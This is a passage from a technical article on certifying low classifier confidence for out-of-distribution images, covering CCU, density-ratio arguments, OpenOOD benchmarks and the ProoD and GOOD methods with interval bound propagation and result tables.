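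CCU resisted the attack somewhat better than outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, though both had AUCs well below the 0.5 of random guessing. On handwritten digits, CCU did much worse than outlier exposure. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, its adversarial AUC against letters was 0.031, compared with 0.509 for outlier exposure. The mixtures therefore don't seem to offer dependable protection for images that resemble those in the task.

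### Which images are far in practice

CCU's formula can be used to estimate how unlike the training data these photographs are under the mixtures. Since confidence is at most w + (1 − w)/K, a confidence c with ten classes requires a weight w of at least (c − 0.1)/0.9. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured mean confidences that imply an average weight of at least 0.25 on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, 0.12 on house numbers and 0.03 on classrooms. A certificate at 11% requires a weight of no more than about 0.011 throughout the ball. Some individual photographs may meet that condition, but the average weight in each dataset is above the limit.

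The calculation also shows that an attack succeeds partly because the density model treats the altered image as in-distribution. An altered photograph with 90% confidence must have a weight of at least 0.89, so at λ = 1 its in-distribution density under the mixtures is at least eight times its out-distribution density. Training the network to be less confident might lower the confidence on such an image but could not produce a certificate, because the certificate must hold even if the network's confidence is 100%.

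Some noise also doesn't count as far from the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested blurred uniform noise, which CCU recognised easily when it was unaltered, with an AUC of 0.995 when the task was CIFAR-10 and 1.000 when it was SVHN. After the attack, with changes of up to 0.01 and 0.03 respectively, the AUC fell to 0.380 and 0.057. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in photographs, and that seems to be enough to let small changes to the noise produce high confidence.

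Uniform noise is the only input in these experiments that is reliably far from the training data. The asymptotic guarantee also covers inputs with pixel values far outside the normal range, which no valid image has. Meinke's thesis, *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers*, similarly describes the guarantees as limited to "very specific types of adversarial perturbations" and to data that are very easy to tell from the in-distribution. Meinke and colleagues left CCU out of the experiments in their successor paper because earlier tests had shown no benefit over outlier exposure except on very distant data such as uniform noise.

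All these scores date from 2019 and 2020, and newer measurements of CCU are hard to find. They come from small convolutional networks and, in most cases, from an outlier dataset that has since been withdrawn, so they are a poor guide to how well a current classifier would separate one kind of photograph from another. The limit on the certificates is less likely to be out of date, because the size of the certified balls depends only on the two Gaussian mixtures. Using a stronger network with the same mixtures would not change any of the balls.

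## How the choice of distance decides what counts as far

The certified balls depend on how CCU measures distance as well as on the two mixtures. Meinke and Hein considered Euclidean distance a poor measure of how much two images differ, so they replaced it with a Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by how much the training images vary along it. A change of a given size therefore counts for more in a direction where the training images vary little.

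### Rescaling by the training images

The calculation starts from the covariance matrix of the augmented training images. Its eigenvectors u_1, u_2, … are the principal components, a set of perpendicular directions in the space of images, and each eigenvalue λ_i is the variance of the images along u_i. With λ_1 as the largest eigenvalue, the distance is

dist(x, y)² = Σ_i (u_i · (x − y))² / c_i, where c_i = max(λ_i, λ_1/1,000,000).

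The c_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix C, which sets the shape of all 200 Gaussian components. The floor of one millionth of λ_1 prevents division by zero. In handwritten digits, for example, a corner pixel may be black in every training image, and without the floor, an image with even slight grey in that corner would be infinitely far from the data.

One unit of distance along u_i corresponds to a pixel change of Euclidean length √c_i. Since the c_i can differ by a factor of a million, a unit can mean a change 1,000 times larger in one direction than in another.

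Photographs come close to covering this whole range. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) found that the first 16 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 principal components hold 72% of the variance, while the last 1,024 together hold 0.02%. The leading components of images are usually smooth. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) analyses a collection of cropped object photographs in which the first component separates dark images from bright ones and accounts for about 24% of the variance, and the top five all describe coarse, low-frequency patterns. The components with the least variance mostly describe fine detail.

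For a rough estimate of how this affects distances in CIFAR-10, suppose that pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is about right, and that the first component holds a quarter of the variance. The total variance is then 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192, so λ_1 is 48 and the floor is 0.000048. The last 1,024 components have an average variance of about 0.000038, so the floor applies to at least some of them. One unit of distance is a change of length 6.9 along the first component and 0.0069 along a component at the floor.

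The table shows these figures applied to some changes in an image, assuming that the first component is pure brightness and that the fine patterns lie in directions at the floor.

| Change | Euclidean length | Distance in CCU's units |
|---|---|---|
| All black to all white | 55.4 | 8 |
| Average image to a typical training image | 13.9 | about 55 |
| Average image to uniform noise | about 16 | 1,000 or more |
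| Fine pattern, each pixel one grey level up or down | 0.22 | 31 |
| Fine pattern, each pixel 0.01 up or down | 0.55 | 80 |

In Euclidean distance, uniform noise is hardly farther from the average image than a training photograph is. After rescaling, it is roughly twenty times as far away as the photograph, because noise varies as much in the directions where photographs vary little as in those where they vary a lot. This makes it easy for CCU to certify low confidence on uniform noise. But after rescaling, adding a pattern too faint to see also moves an image almost four times as far as changing it from black to white.

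*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), which Meinke and Hein cite, used a similar rescaling. It reports that adversarial changes put abnormal weight on the low-variance components, and that the variance of an image's rescaled coefficients often revealed them. An attacker who knows about the rescaling can remove detail instead. In a photograph with the same statistics as CIFAR-10, the content of the last 1,024 components amounts to about 0.0035 per pixel on average. Erasing it can reduce the squared distance from the average image by up to 1,024, and that distance is about 3,072 for a typical training image. Invisible smoothing can therefore bring a photograph from outside CIFAR-10 closer to the average image than many CIFAR-10 images are. This may partly explain why small pixel changes defeated CCU on photographs.

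### Distances that fit inside the image cube

The diagonal of the image cube is 55.4, so two valid images can be at most 55.4/√c units apart along a component with variance c. In the example, this limit is 8 units along the first component and 8,000 along a component whose variance is at the floor.

A guarantee that begins at a given distance may thus be reachable through some changes but not others. In the idealised pair of Gaussians with widths 1 and 2, low confidence began 75.4 units from the centre. A picture that differs from the average image only in components with a variance above 0.54 cannot get that far, because 55.4/√0.54 is 75.4. Such a picture could be a soft-focus photograph of an object from none of the ten classes, and the density ratio would still allow the network full confidence.

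An image needs a lot of fine detail to be far enough from the centre for the guarantee to apply. An ordinary photograph of an unknown object usually has about as much fine detail as the training photographs. Uniform noise has far more, and a blank white image has none. If the first component is pure brightness and the average image is mid-grey, the white image is only 4 units from the centre, compared with about 55 for a typical training image.

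### From pixel changes to an ellipsoid

CCU certifies ellipsoids that are long in the directions where training images vary a lot and thin in the others. An ellipsoid must contain a small cube of images to cover every change of up to r per pixel value.

The corners of the cube are farthest from its middle, at a Euclidean distance of r√d for d pixel values. Since one unit of CCU's distance is never shorter than √c_min, where c_min is the smallest of the c_i, a radius of

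R = r·√d / √c_min

is always enough. For r = 0.01 and d = 3,072, the numerator is 0.554. With c_min at the floor, √c_min is √λ_1/1,000, so R = 554/√λ_1. In the example λ_1 is 48 and R is 80.

Bitterwolf and colleagues made this conversion but wrote it with the largest eigenvalue of C. It should use the largest eigenvalue of the inverse of C, which is 1/c_min. As written, their formula gives a radius of 3.8 in the example, and an ellipsoid of that size doesn't contain the cube. This seems to be a notation error, since they attribute the large radius to the extreme spread of the eigenvalues, which makes the radius large only if the formula uses the inverse.

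A radius of 80 is far too large for photographs. Two typical training images are about 78 units apart, so the ellipsoid around one of them reaches roughly as far as the others and easily contains the average image. If the ellipsoid contains the centre of any in-component, the formula for b(R), the upper bound on the density ratio, uses that component's peak density. Every out-component is at least twice as wide, so its peak is lower by a factor of at least 2³⁰⁷². With 100 out-components, b(R) is at least 2³⁰⁷²/100, or about 10⁹²³, so the bound on confidence is 100%.

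A larger λ_1 wouldn't make the certificate useful. A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so λ_1 can't exceed 768 and R can't fall below 20. A tighter conversion wouldn't help either. In the example, changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction moves an image by about 35 units on average, so a valid radius must be at least that large. For a Gaussian pair with widths 1 and 2 and a shared centre, the bound is useful only when the image lies more than 3R from the centre. That distance is 105 units for R = 35 and 240 for R = 80, while typical photographs lie about 55 units from the centre.

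Uniform noise is harder to explain. At 1,000 units or more it should have passed this test, yet the bound that Bitterwolf and colleagues calculated for it on CIFAR-10 was also empty. This may be because their stronger augmentation changes the covariance matrix, and with it every distance, or because 100 trained components behave quite differently from a single pair. The arithmetic is clearer for handwritten digits, where they allowed changes of 0.3. The required radius is 8,400/√λ_1, while uniform noise is typically no more than about 16,200/√λ_1 from the average digit. That is less than twice the radius, so an out-component twice as wide as the in-component can't give a useful bound.

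### The average image

The average of all the CIFAR-10 training images is a brownish-grey blur that shows no animal or vehicle. Yet a single Gaussian fitted to the training images is centred on this average, so the blur gets a higher in-distribution density than any real photograph.

The density ratio doesn't correct this, because when the two components share a centre, the ratio is also highest there. Spreading the in-distribution over 100 components creates more such images, because expectation-maximisation places each component's centre at a weighted average of the training images assigned to it. At each of these centres the ratio is at least 10⁹²³, by the same calculation as for the ellipsoid. The rule that makes out-components at least twice as wide gives CCU its low confidence far from the training data, but it also removes any protection at the centres.

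A test of typicality would reject the blur. Describing each image by its distance from the centre and its direction makes the same correction. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this change of coordinates multiplies the density by a factor containing r^(d−1), where r is the distance and d is the number of dimensions. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the density as a function of r is then proportional to r³⁰⁷¹·exp(−r²/2), which is zero at the centre and highest at r = 55.4. The images and their probabilities are unchanged, but the average image goes from having the highest density in the original coordinates to having the lowest in the new ones.

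### Why a perfect density is not enough

Le Lan and Dinh build on this effect in a general argument about methods that flag low-density inputs as anomalies. They assume that the true density is known exactly, so there are no estimation errors. Their argument has four premises.

1. The numbers given to a model are only one representation of an object. A photograph can be a grid of pixel values, a compressed file or a list of features.
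2. An invertible change of representation loses no information, so with unlimited data it should not change which objects count as anomalies.
3. Such a change does alter densities. If z = f(x), the density at z is p(x)/|det J(x)|, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.
4. By choosing f suitably, one can produce any ranking of the inputs.

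A density ranking alone can't determine which objects are anomalies, since another equally informative representation gives a different ranking.

The fourth premise is the surprising one. To prove it, Le Lan and Dinh take any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number and construct a map under which the new density at each point equals s(x). They leave all the coordinates unchanged except the last, which they replace with the integral of p/s along that coordinate. The determinant is then p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by it leaves s(x). (The proof requires the original density to be positive on a convex space.)

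Changing coordinates can reverse which of two points looks more anomalous. Let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so x = 0.1 looks more anomalous. If we describe the same quantity by z = x⁴, the density is 1/(2√z). The two points become z = 0.0001 and z = 0.6561, with densities of 50 and 0.62, so the point at x = 0.9 now looks more anomalous.

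Le Lan and Dinh's second theorem shows that mapping the data to a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, and measuring density there does not avoid the problem. In two or more dimensions, for any two points, there is an invertible map that exchanges their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map rotates a small region so that one point takes the place of the other, and the rotation fades to nothing at the edge of the region. Testing for typicality in the new coordinates fails for the same reason.

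The second premise is the easiest to dispute. It covers every continuous invertible map, including ones that no engineer would use, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely scramble inputs to mislead a detector. Nearby pixel values also look alike to a person, so they aren't an arbitrary code. But rejecting the premise on these grounds relies on knowledge about pixels that the density doesn't contain. Ordinary choices, such as how a camera responds to light or how software shrinks an image, also affect the representation. The argument therefore leaves open that density methods can work, but shows that their success depends on an assumption about the representation that users seldom state.

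### What carries over to CCU

This argument only partly applies to CCU because CCU uses two densities. An invertible map divides the in-distribution and out-distribution densities at a point by the same determinant, which cancels in their ratio. The weight w(x) is therefore the same in every representation, provided that both densities are transformed exactly. Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios for this reason, but note that these ratios require an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. Ranking by a single density is equivalent to guessing that anomalies are uniformly distributed, and whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates.

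The Gaussian mixtures don't carry over so well. CCU fits them to data in a particular representation, and after a nonlinear map the same data would generally lead to different mixtures and a different ratio. Linear maps are an exception. If every image x becomes Mx for an invertible matrix M, the covariance matrix C becomes MCMᵀ, and

(Mx − My)ᵀ(MCMᵀ)⁻¹(Mx − My) = (x − y)ᵀC⁻¹(x − y).

Without the floor, converting red, green and blue values into brightness and two colour differences would not change CCU's distance, because the conversion is linear. It does change Euclidean distance. With the floor, CCU's distance can change slightly, because the conversion can alter which directions have a variance below one millionth of the largest. Squaring every pixel value, which roughly converts stored values into amounts of light, isn't linear and changes CCU's distance even without the floor.

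A change of coordinates can also change which inputs count as infinitely far away. For example, each pixel value t can be replaced with log(t/(1 − t)), which is invertible for values strictly between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.999 becomes 6.9, and values approaching 0 or 1 go to minus or plus infinity. If CCU used these coordinates, its asymptotic guarantee would apply inside the image cube, and confidence would fall to 1/K as any pixel approached pure black or pure white. The classifier would then have low confidence on ordinary handwritten digits, since most of a digit image is pure black. In pixel coordinates, the theorem's limit is reached only outside the cube, where no real image lies. The proof is valid in either case, but the choice of coordinates decides whether the guarantee covers inputs where low confidence is useful, inputs where it is harmful, or only inputs that cannot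 occur.

### Near and far in meaning

In benchmarks for OOD detection, "near" and "far" have a different meaning. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, classifies foreign images as near-OOD if they differ from the training images only in what they show, and as far-OOD if they also differ obviously in style or type. For CIFAR-10, the updated *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, another set of small object photographs, as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far. The labels determine whether an image is foreign at all, so Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR data.

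ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 varied classes, which made it hard for them to say which meanings are near. They instead grouped the foreign datasets by how well existing detectors recognised them. "Near" here means difficult, so detectors naturally do worse on the near group.

The table shows the average AUCs that Zhang and colleagues measured for an ordinary network's confidence and for outlier exposure. They didn't test outlier exposure on the full ImageNet task.

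| Task | Ordinary, near-OOD | Ordinary, far-OOD | Outlier exposure, near-OOD | Outlier exposure, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.948 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.883 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.848 | 0.890 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.760 | 0.852 | – | – |

On CIFAR-100, both outlier exposure and the ordinary network did worse on the far group than on the near one. Outlier exposure may have done worse because its training outliers came from ImageNet, which is also the source of Tiny ImageNet, but that can't explain the ordinary network's result. Even a large difference in appearance doesn't guarantee that a network will be less confident.

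CCU's distance has little basis for separating the near group from the training data. Zhang and colleagues note that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which share a source, differ almost only in content. Photographs from the two sets should therefore have similar variances along most components and lie at similar distances from the average image.

A direction's variance also doesn't indicate how much it helps to identify what an image shows. When Prach and Lampert trained a network on only the first 16 components of CIFAR-10, it classified 43% of test images correctly. A network trained on components 513 to 3,072, which hold just 2% of the variance, reached 85%. Even the last 1,024 gave 39%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. The low-variance directions therefore carry information about the class, and enlarging them makes some sense. But the rescaling uses only variance, so it enlarges irrelevant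 details as much as equally faint ones that help separate cats from dogs.

Recent detectors still find the near group harder, even with much stronger models. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with written descriptions. With CIFAR-10 as the task, its detector has an AUC of 1.000 on handwritten digits but 0.918 on CIFAR-100. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it also accepts 37% of CIFAR-100 images. With ImageNet as the task, its AUC is 0.967 on textures and 0.842 on NINCO, a hand-picked set of near-OOD photographs. *DUO* (2026), a detector based on a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into images step by step), has an average AUC of 0.835 on near-OOD images, compared with 0.794 for the next-best method. *DUO* attributes the difficulty to low-level statistics and object-like structure that the foreign images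 share with the task's own. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds a third group, extreme-OOD, to benchmarks that lack one, and reports results on these most distant inputs separately.

Geometric distance can also place an image of a familiar object far from the training data. A blurred or grainy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and Zhang and colleagues count such altered images as genuine in a harder version of their test. All the current methods they tried performed significantly worse on this version. In the CIFAR-10 example, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.015 to each pixel, or about four grey levels, would move a typical training image from 55 units to beyond 75.4. The idealised pair of Gaussians would then give a nearly uniform prediction for a photograph that most people could still recognise at once. Methods that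 measure distance between a network's learned features are meant to avoid such errors, but that distance is not directly linked to distance between images.

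## A certified discriminator in place of a density model

CCU's density weight can be high for a slightly altered out-of-distribution photograph, and then nothing in the formula keeps the confidence low. Meinke and colleagues replaced the two densities with a discriminator, a small neural network that estimates the probability that an input is in-distribution. They call the whole method ProoD, for provable out-of-distribution detector. Unlike an ordinary learned detector, the discriminator has a proven upper limit on its output for every small change to a given image.

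### One number to bound

ProoD keeps CCU's weighted average of the classifier's output and the uniform distribution. Only the weight changes. It is now

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x))),

where g(x) is the discriminator's single output score. CCU's bound on confidence still holds, and in terms of w it is

1/K + w(x)·(K − 1)/K.

This expression increases with w, so it reaches its maximum over a ball where w does. If there are ten classes and w is at most 0.3 for every image in the ball, confidence there can't exceed 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%.

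As in CCU, the classifier can be a network of any size and design, while the discriminator stays small enough to analyse. The balls also have a more convenient shape than CCU's ellipsoids, because they contain every valid image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most ε, the kind of change attacks usually make.

### Interval bound propagation

Meinke and colleagues bound g over such a ball using interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP starts with the lowest and highest value of each pixel and computes lower and upper bounds for every unit, layer by layer. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP can apply it directly to both bounds.

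Take two inputs, 0.5 and 0.3, that may each change by 0.1. Their intervals are [0.4, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.4]. Suppose that the hidden layer has two units,

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂),

and that the output is g = 1 − 2h₁ − 2h₂. The largest possible h₁ is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0 and the smallest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4. For h₂ the interval is [0.6, 1.0]. Both output weights are negative, so the upper bound on g uses the lower ends:

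g ≤ 1 − 2 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = −1.

This gives w ≤ 0.27 and, with ten classes, a confidence of at most 34%.

The bound is valid but loose. The smallest h₁ requires x₂ = 0.4 and the smallest h₂ requires x₂ = 0.2, so the two can't occur together. Here g simplifies to 1 − 6x₁, and its true maximum is −1.4, which would limit confidence to 28%. IBP gives a looser bound because it bounds each unit separately, without accounting for the inputs they share.

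*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) writes the same calculation in terms of a centre and a width, which makes it easier to see how the slack builds up. Before the ReLU, h₁ is centred at 0.7 and extends (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3 to either side. Each layer multiplies the widths by the absolute values of its weights, so positive and negative weights never cancel. In an ordinary deep network, the intervals soon become too wide to be useful. Training against the bounds keeps the intervals narrow, though this works best with few layers.

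### GOOD, which certified the whole classifier

IBP had already produced the certificate for the chimpanzee picture. Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained it with a method called GOOD, for guaranteed out-of-distribution detection, which runs IBP through the classifier itself. This requires an upper bound B_kl on the difference between every pair of class scores, f_k − f_l. The probability of class k is then at most

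1 / [exp(−B_k1) + … + exp(−B_kK)].

There are K² such differences, or 10,000 for a task with a hundred classes. Early in training, the bounds can be several orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary classification loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore penalise a logarithm of the largest bound and increase ε gradually.

GOOD worked well on house numbers, classifying 96.3% of them correctly, with a guaranteed AUC of 0.973 against CIFAR-100 photographs under changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value. CIFAR-10 was harder, and the table shows how the results there depended on the share of each batch's outliers that received the worst-case penalty. The foreign images in the table come from CIFAR-100, with changes of up to 0.01.

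| Outliers with worst-case penalty | Accuracy | AUC, unaltered | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 0.929 | 0 |
| 40% | 89.5% | 0.896 | 0.248 |
| 80% | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.423 |
| 100% | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.542 |

An ordinary network of the same design also reached 90.1%, so the penalty itself did not lower accuracy. The design did, because GOOD requires a fairly shallow network to keep the IBP bounds tight, whereas a standard ResNet18 classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 correctly. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with OpenImages as the outlier set, the 80% version reached only 87.4%. On CIFAR-100, the same settings never produced a classifier with accuracy above 25%.

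ProoD's discriminator makes a single yes-or-no decision, so it needs only one bound however many classes there are. It has five layers and takes up 11 megabytes, compared with 135 for GOOD's network. Meinke and colleagues tried ten discriminators of different sizes and found that larger ones gave no better guarantees.

### Training in two stages

The discriminator comes first. For task images x and outliers z, its loss is

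mean over x of log(1 + exp(−g(x))) + mean over z of log(1 + exp(ḡ(z))),

where ḡ(z) is the IBP upper bound on g over the ball around z. The loss is asymmetric. A task image counts at its actual score, but an outlier counts at the worst score that IBP can't rule out. In the small example, the outlier's actual score is −2, which would give a loss of 0.13, but the bound of −1 gives 0.31.

ProoD therefore does not protect genuine images. An attacker can still alter a photograph of a dog so that the classifier mislabels it or loses confidence in it. Meinke and colleagues accept this because making a classifier robust on genuine images usually reduces its accuracy.

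In the second stage they freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with outlier exposure, applying the loss to the weighted average instead of to the classifier's own output. They call this semi-joint training. Freezing the discriminator preserves its bounds, and training on the average lets the classifier adapt to the weights it will receive. On an unaltered foreign image, the classifier usually gives a nearly uniform prediction by itself. On an altered one, the discriminator limits the confidence of the weighted average when the classifier fails.

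One can also train the two networks separately and combine them afterwards. With CIFAR-10 as the task, this worked nearly as well as semi-joint training, giving a guaranteed AUC of 0.447 against CIFAR-100 compared with 0.461. On larger images of animals, tested against flowers, separate training gave 0.501 and semi-joint training gave 0.575. Separate training is useful in practice because it adds guarantees to a classifier already in use without changing any of its labels.

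The discriminator's loss gives equal weight to genuine images and worst-case foreign ones, as if half of all inputs were attacks, so w is low even on many genuine images. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant Δ, the bias shift, to g after training the discriminator and before training the classifier. This multiplies the odds w/(1 − w) by exp(Δ). A shift of 3 corresponds to expecting about 20 genuine inputs for every foreign one, and a shift of 5 to about 148.

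The shift Δ loosens every certificate. If w is at most 0.3 in some ball, a shift of 3 raises that limit to 0.90, and the bound on confidence rises from 37% to 91%. If Δ were learned in training, it would keep growing, because a larger shift increases confidence on genuine images, and the guarantees would eventually disappear. Meinke and colleagues instead tried whole numbers from 0 to 6 and compared the results on images from the outlier collection. Among the versions that detected unaltered images better than plain outlier exposure, they picked the one with the best guaranteed AUC. If no version did, they took the one with the best ordinary AUC. This gave shifts of 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for the animal images.

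### Low confidence along a ray

An ordinary ReLU discriminator could itself become certain, far from the data, that an input is genuine. ProoD prevents this with a restriction on the last layer. Write h_j for the activations of the last hidden layer, v_j for the output weights and b for the output offset, so that

g(x) = v_1·h_1(x) + … + v_n·h_n(x) + b.

Meinke and colleagues force every v_j to be negative by setting it to −exp(s_j) and training s_j. The activations come from a ReLU and can't be negative, so each active unit counts as evidence that the input is foreign, and g can never exceed b. With b = 0, w could never rise above 0.5, even for genuine images. To avoid trouble early in training, Meinke and colleagues start b at 3, which lets w reach about 0.95.

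To prove the limit, follow the ray αx outwards. Beyond some α it stays in a single region where the discriminator is affine, for the same reason as in Hein's theorem. There each activation is a straight line in α,

h_j(αx) = α·u_j + d_j.

No slope u_j can be negative, because the activation would then eventually fall below zero. If at least one u_j is positive, the score

g(αx) = α·(v_1·u_1 + … + v_n·u_n) + constant

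has a strictly negative slope. It tends to minus infinity, w tends to 0, and the prediction tends to 1/K for every class.

The proof requires at least one activation to grow. If all the u_j are zero, the activations stop changing along the ray, and w settles at a constant below 1 because g can't exceed b. Confidence therefore doesn't tend to 1 on any ray, but its upper bound may be too high to be useful. With b at its starting value of 3 and a shift of 3, the bound is 99.8% for ten classes.

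The condition is easy to check for a given direction. Dividing the activations by a growing α makes the effect of the offsets vanish, so the u_j are the activations that the discriminator would have at x if every offset in its hidden layers were zero. Checking every direction is harder. If all of them passed, the slopes of g over directions of unit length would have a maximum below zero, because they vary continuously, and that maximum would give a common rate of decline. The theorem treats each ray separately and doesn't establish such a rate, so one direction may need a far greater α than another.

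The guarantee also gives no distance threshold. Suppose g(αx) = 3 − 0.5α along some ray. Then w falls below 1% only when g is below −4.6, which requires α to exceed about 15. At the image itself (α = 1), w is still 0.92 and the bound on confidence is 93%. With a slope of −0.05, α would have to exceed about 150. If an image already contains a pixel of full brightness, any α above 1 takes it outside the range of valid images.

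α also does not measure distance from the training data, because it scales the input away from the origin, which for images is solid black. If a dark photograph's brightest pixel value is 0.05, scaling by 15 raises it to 0.75. The result may be an ordinary picture that is closer to the training images than the dark one was.

Meinke and colleagues searched for rays on which the limit fails. From a random point on a sphere of radius 100, they took 20,000 gradient steps along the sphere to make g as large as possible, then moved out to a radius of 1,000 and took 20,000 more. They repeated this for 100 directions. At each scale they recorded the highest w across these directions, and it fell to zero as the scale grew. The search makes a large set of bad directions unlikely, but 100 attempts could miss a narrow one in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

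In another test, they moved outwards from CIFAR-100 images in random directions and averaged the confidence of several networks trained on CIFAR-10. The average settled at 10% only for ProoD and GOOD. Every unit in GOOD's last hidden layer happened to switch off in the regions they examined, but there is no proof that this happens elsewhere.

### Results on three tasks

Meinke and colleagues tested ProoD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet, which consists of larger photographs of nine types of animal. For the CIFAR datasets, they used a ResNet18 classifier and took the training outliers from OpenImages. For Restricted ImageNet, they used the deeper ResNet50 and took the outliers from the rest of ImageNet.

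The bounds and attacks allow changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. The attacks combine several gradient searches with one gradient-free search. They require so much computation that the tests were limited to between 300 and 1,000 foreign images per dataset. Outlier exposure has no guaranteed AUC, because nothing rules out full confidence near a foreign image.

| Task | Foreign images | Outlier exposure: AUC | Outlier exposure: adversarial AUC | ProoD: AUC | ProoD: adversarial AUC | ProoD: guaranteed AUC |
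|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.009 | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 1.000 | 0.027 | 1.000 | 0.597 | 0.583 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred noise | 0.999 | 0.015 | 0.999 | 0.388 | 0.382 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.774 | 0.002 | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.923 | 0.000 | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
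| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 1.000 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.231 | 0.225 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred noise | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.989 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 0.997 | 0.004 | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 0.999 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.662 | 0.657 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Blurred noise | 0.980 | 0.019 | 0.986 | 0.535 | 0.527 |

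ProoD's accuracy was 95.0% on CIFAR-10, 77.2% on CIFAR-100 and 97.3% on Restricted ImageNet, each within 0.2 percentage points of outlier exposure's. Its AUCs on unaltered images were also close to outlier exposure's. The phrase "almost for free" in the paper's title is fair for ordinary performance.

The guarantees are modest. On CIFAR-10 they are roughly comparable to GOOD's for CIFAR-100 photographs and house numbers, and clearly lower for classrooms and blurred noise. They are weakest on CIFAR-100, where the chosen shift of 5 loses most of the guarantee the discriminator could provide. The discriminator alone had a guaranteed AUC of 0.521 against CIFAR-10, but its AUC on unaltered images was only 0.561, too low for it to be of much use as a detector.

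In every row of the table, the guaranteed and adversarial AUCs differ by at most 0.014. The true worst case lies between them, so neither a stronger attack nor a tighter bounding method than IBP could change either value by more than that. Uniform noise is an exception. With CIFAR-10 as the task, the guaranteed AUC against it was 0.350 and the adversarial AUC was 0.947.

Meinke and colleagues showed the value of a proof by attacking ATOM, an adversarially trained detector that Chen and colleagues had proposed. ATOM's published adversarial AUCs were nearly perfect, but the original attacks had missed the images that fool it. With stronger attacks and a smaller permitted change than the one used in ATOM's training, its AUC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 fell to 0.144.

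ProoD also kept its guaranteed AUC above zero under larger input changes than it was trained for. With changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, the guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.461 to 0.392 against CIFAR-100 and from 0.583 to 0.502 against classroom images.

### Reading a guaranteed AUC of 0.46

A guaranteed AUC of 0.461 means that in 46.1% of random pairs of a CIFAR-10 test image and a CIFAR-100 image, the CIFAR-10 image is guaranteed to get higher confidence than any version of the CIFAR-100 image that an attacker could make within the permitted change. There is no such guarantee for the other 53.9%. The attacks succeeded in 53.2% of all pairs, so they defeated the detector in nearly all the pairs without a guarantee.

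The relevant comparison for a figure below 0.5 is with a useful detector under the same attack, and outlier exposure scored 0.009. Random scores would give 0.5, but only because an attacker has nothing to exploit in them. Still, a user who expects every foreign image to be an attack shouldn't rely on ProoD's confidence to identify such images.

A working system also needs a threshold, usually set to accept 95% of genuine images. For ProoD on CIFAR-10, the proven upper bound on the false positive rate at that threshold was 99.9% for CIFAR-100 images and 100% for the other three foreign datasets, which makes the bound useless. It was 100% in every test on the other two tasks.

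An AUC of 0.46 is compatible with such a result. Suppose every altered foreign image could reach a confidence of 95%, and 46% of genuine images score higher. The AUC would be 0.46, but a threshold low enough to accept 95% of genuine images would lie below 95% confidence, so it would also accept every altered foreign image.

The bias shift makes low thresholds especially hard to certify. If 5% of genuine images have a confidence below 60%, the threshold is 60%. Proving that a foreign image stays below it requires w to be at most 0.56 throughout the ball. With a shift of 3, the discriminator's estimate before the shift must then be at most 0.06. On Restricted ImageNet, the discriminator alone can be proven to accept at most 65.2% of altered flower pictures, but it accepted 59.2% of the unaltered ones.

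### Denoising and randomised smoothing

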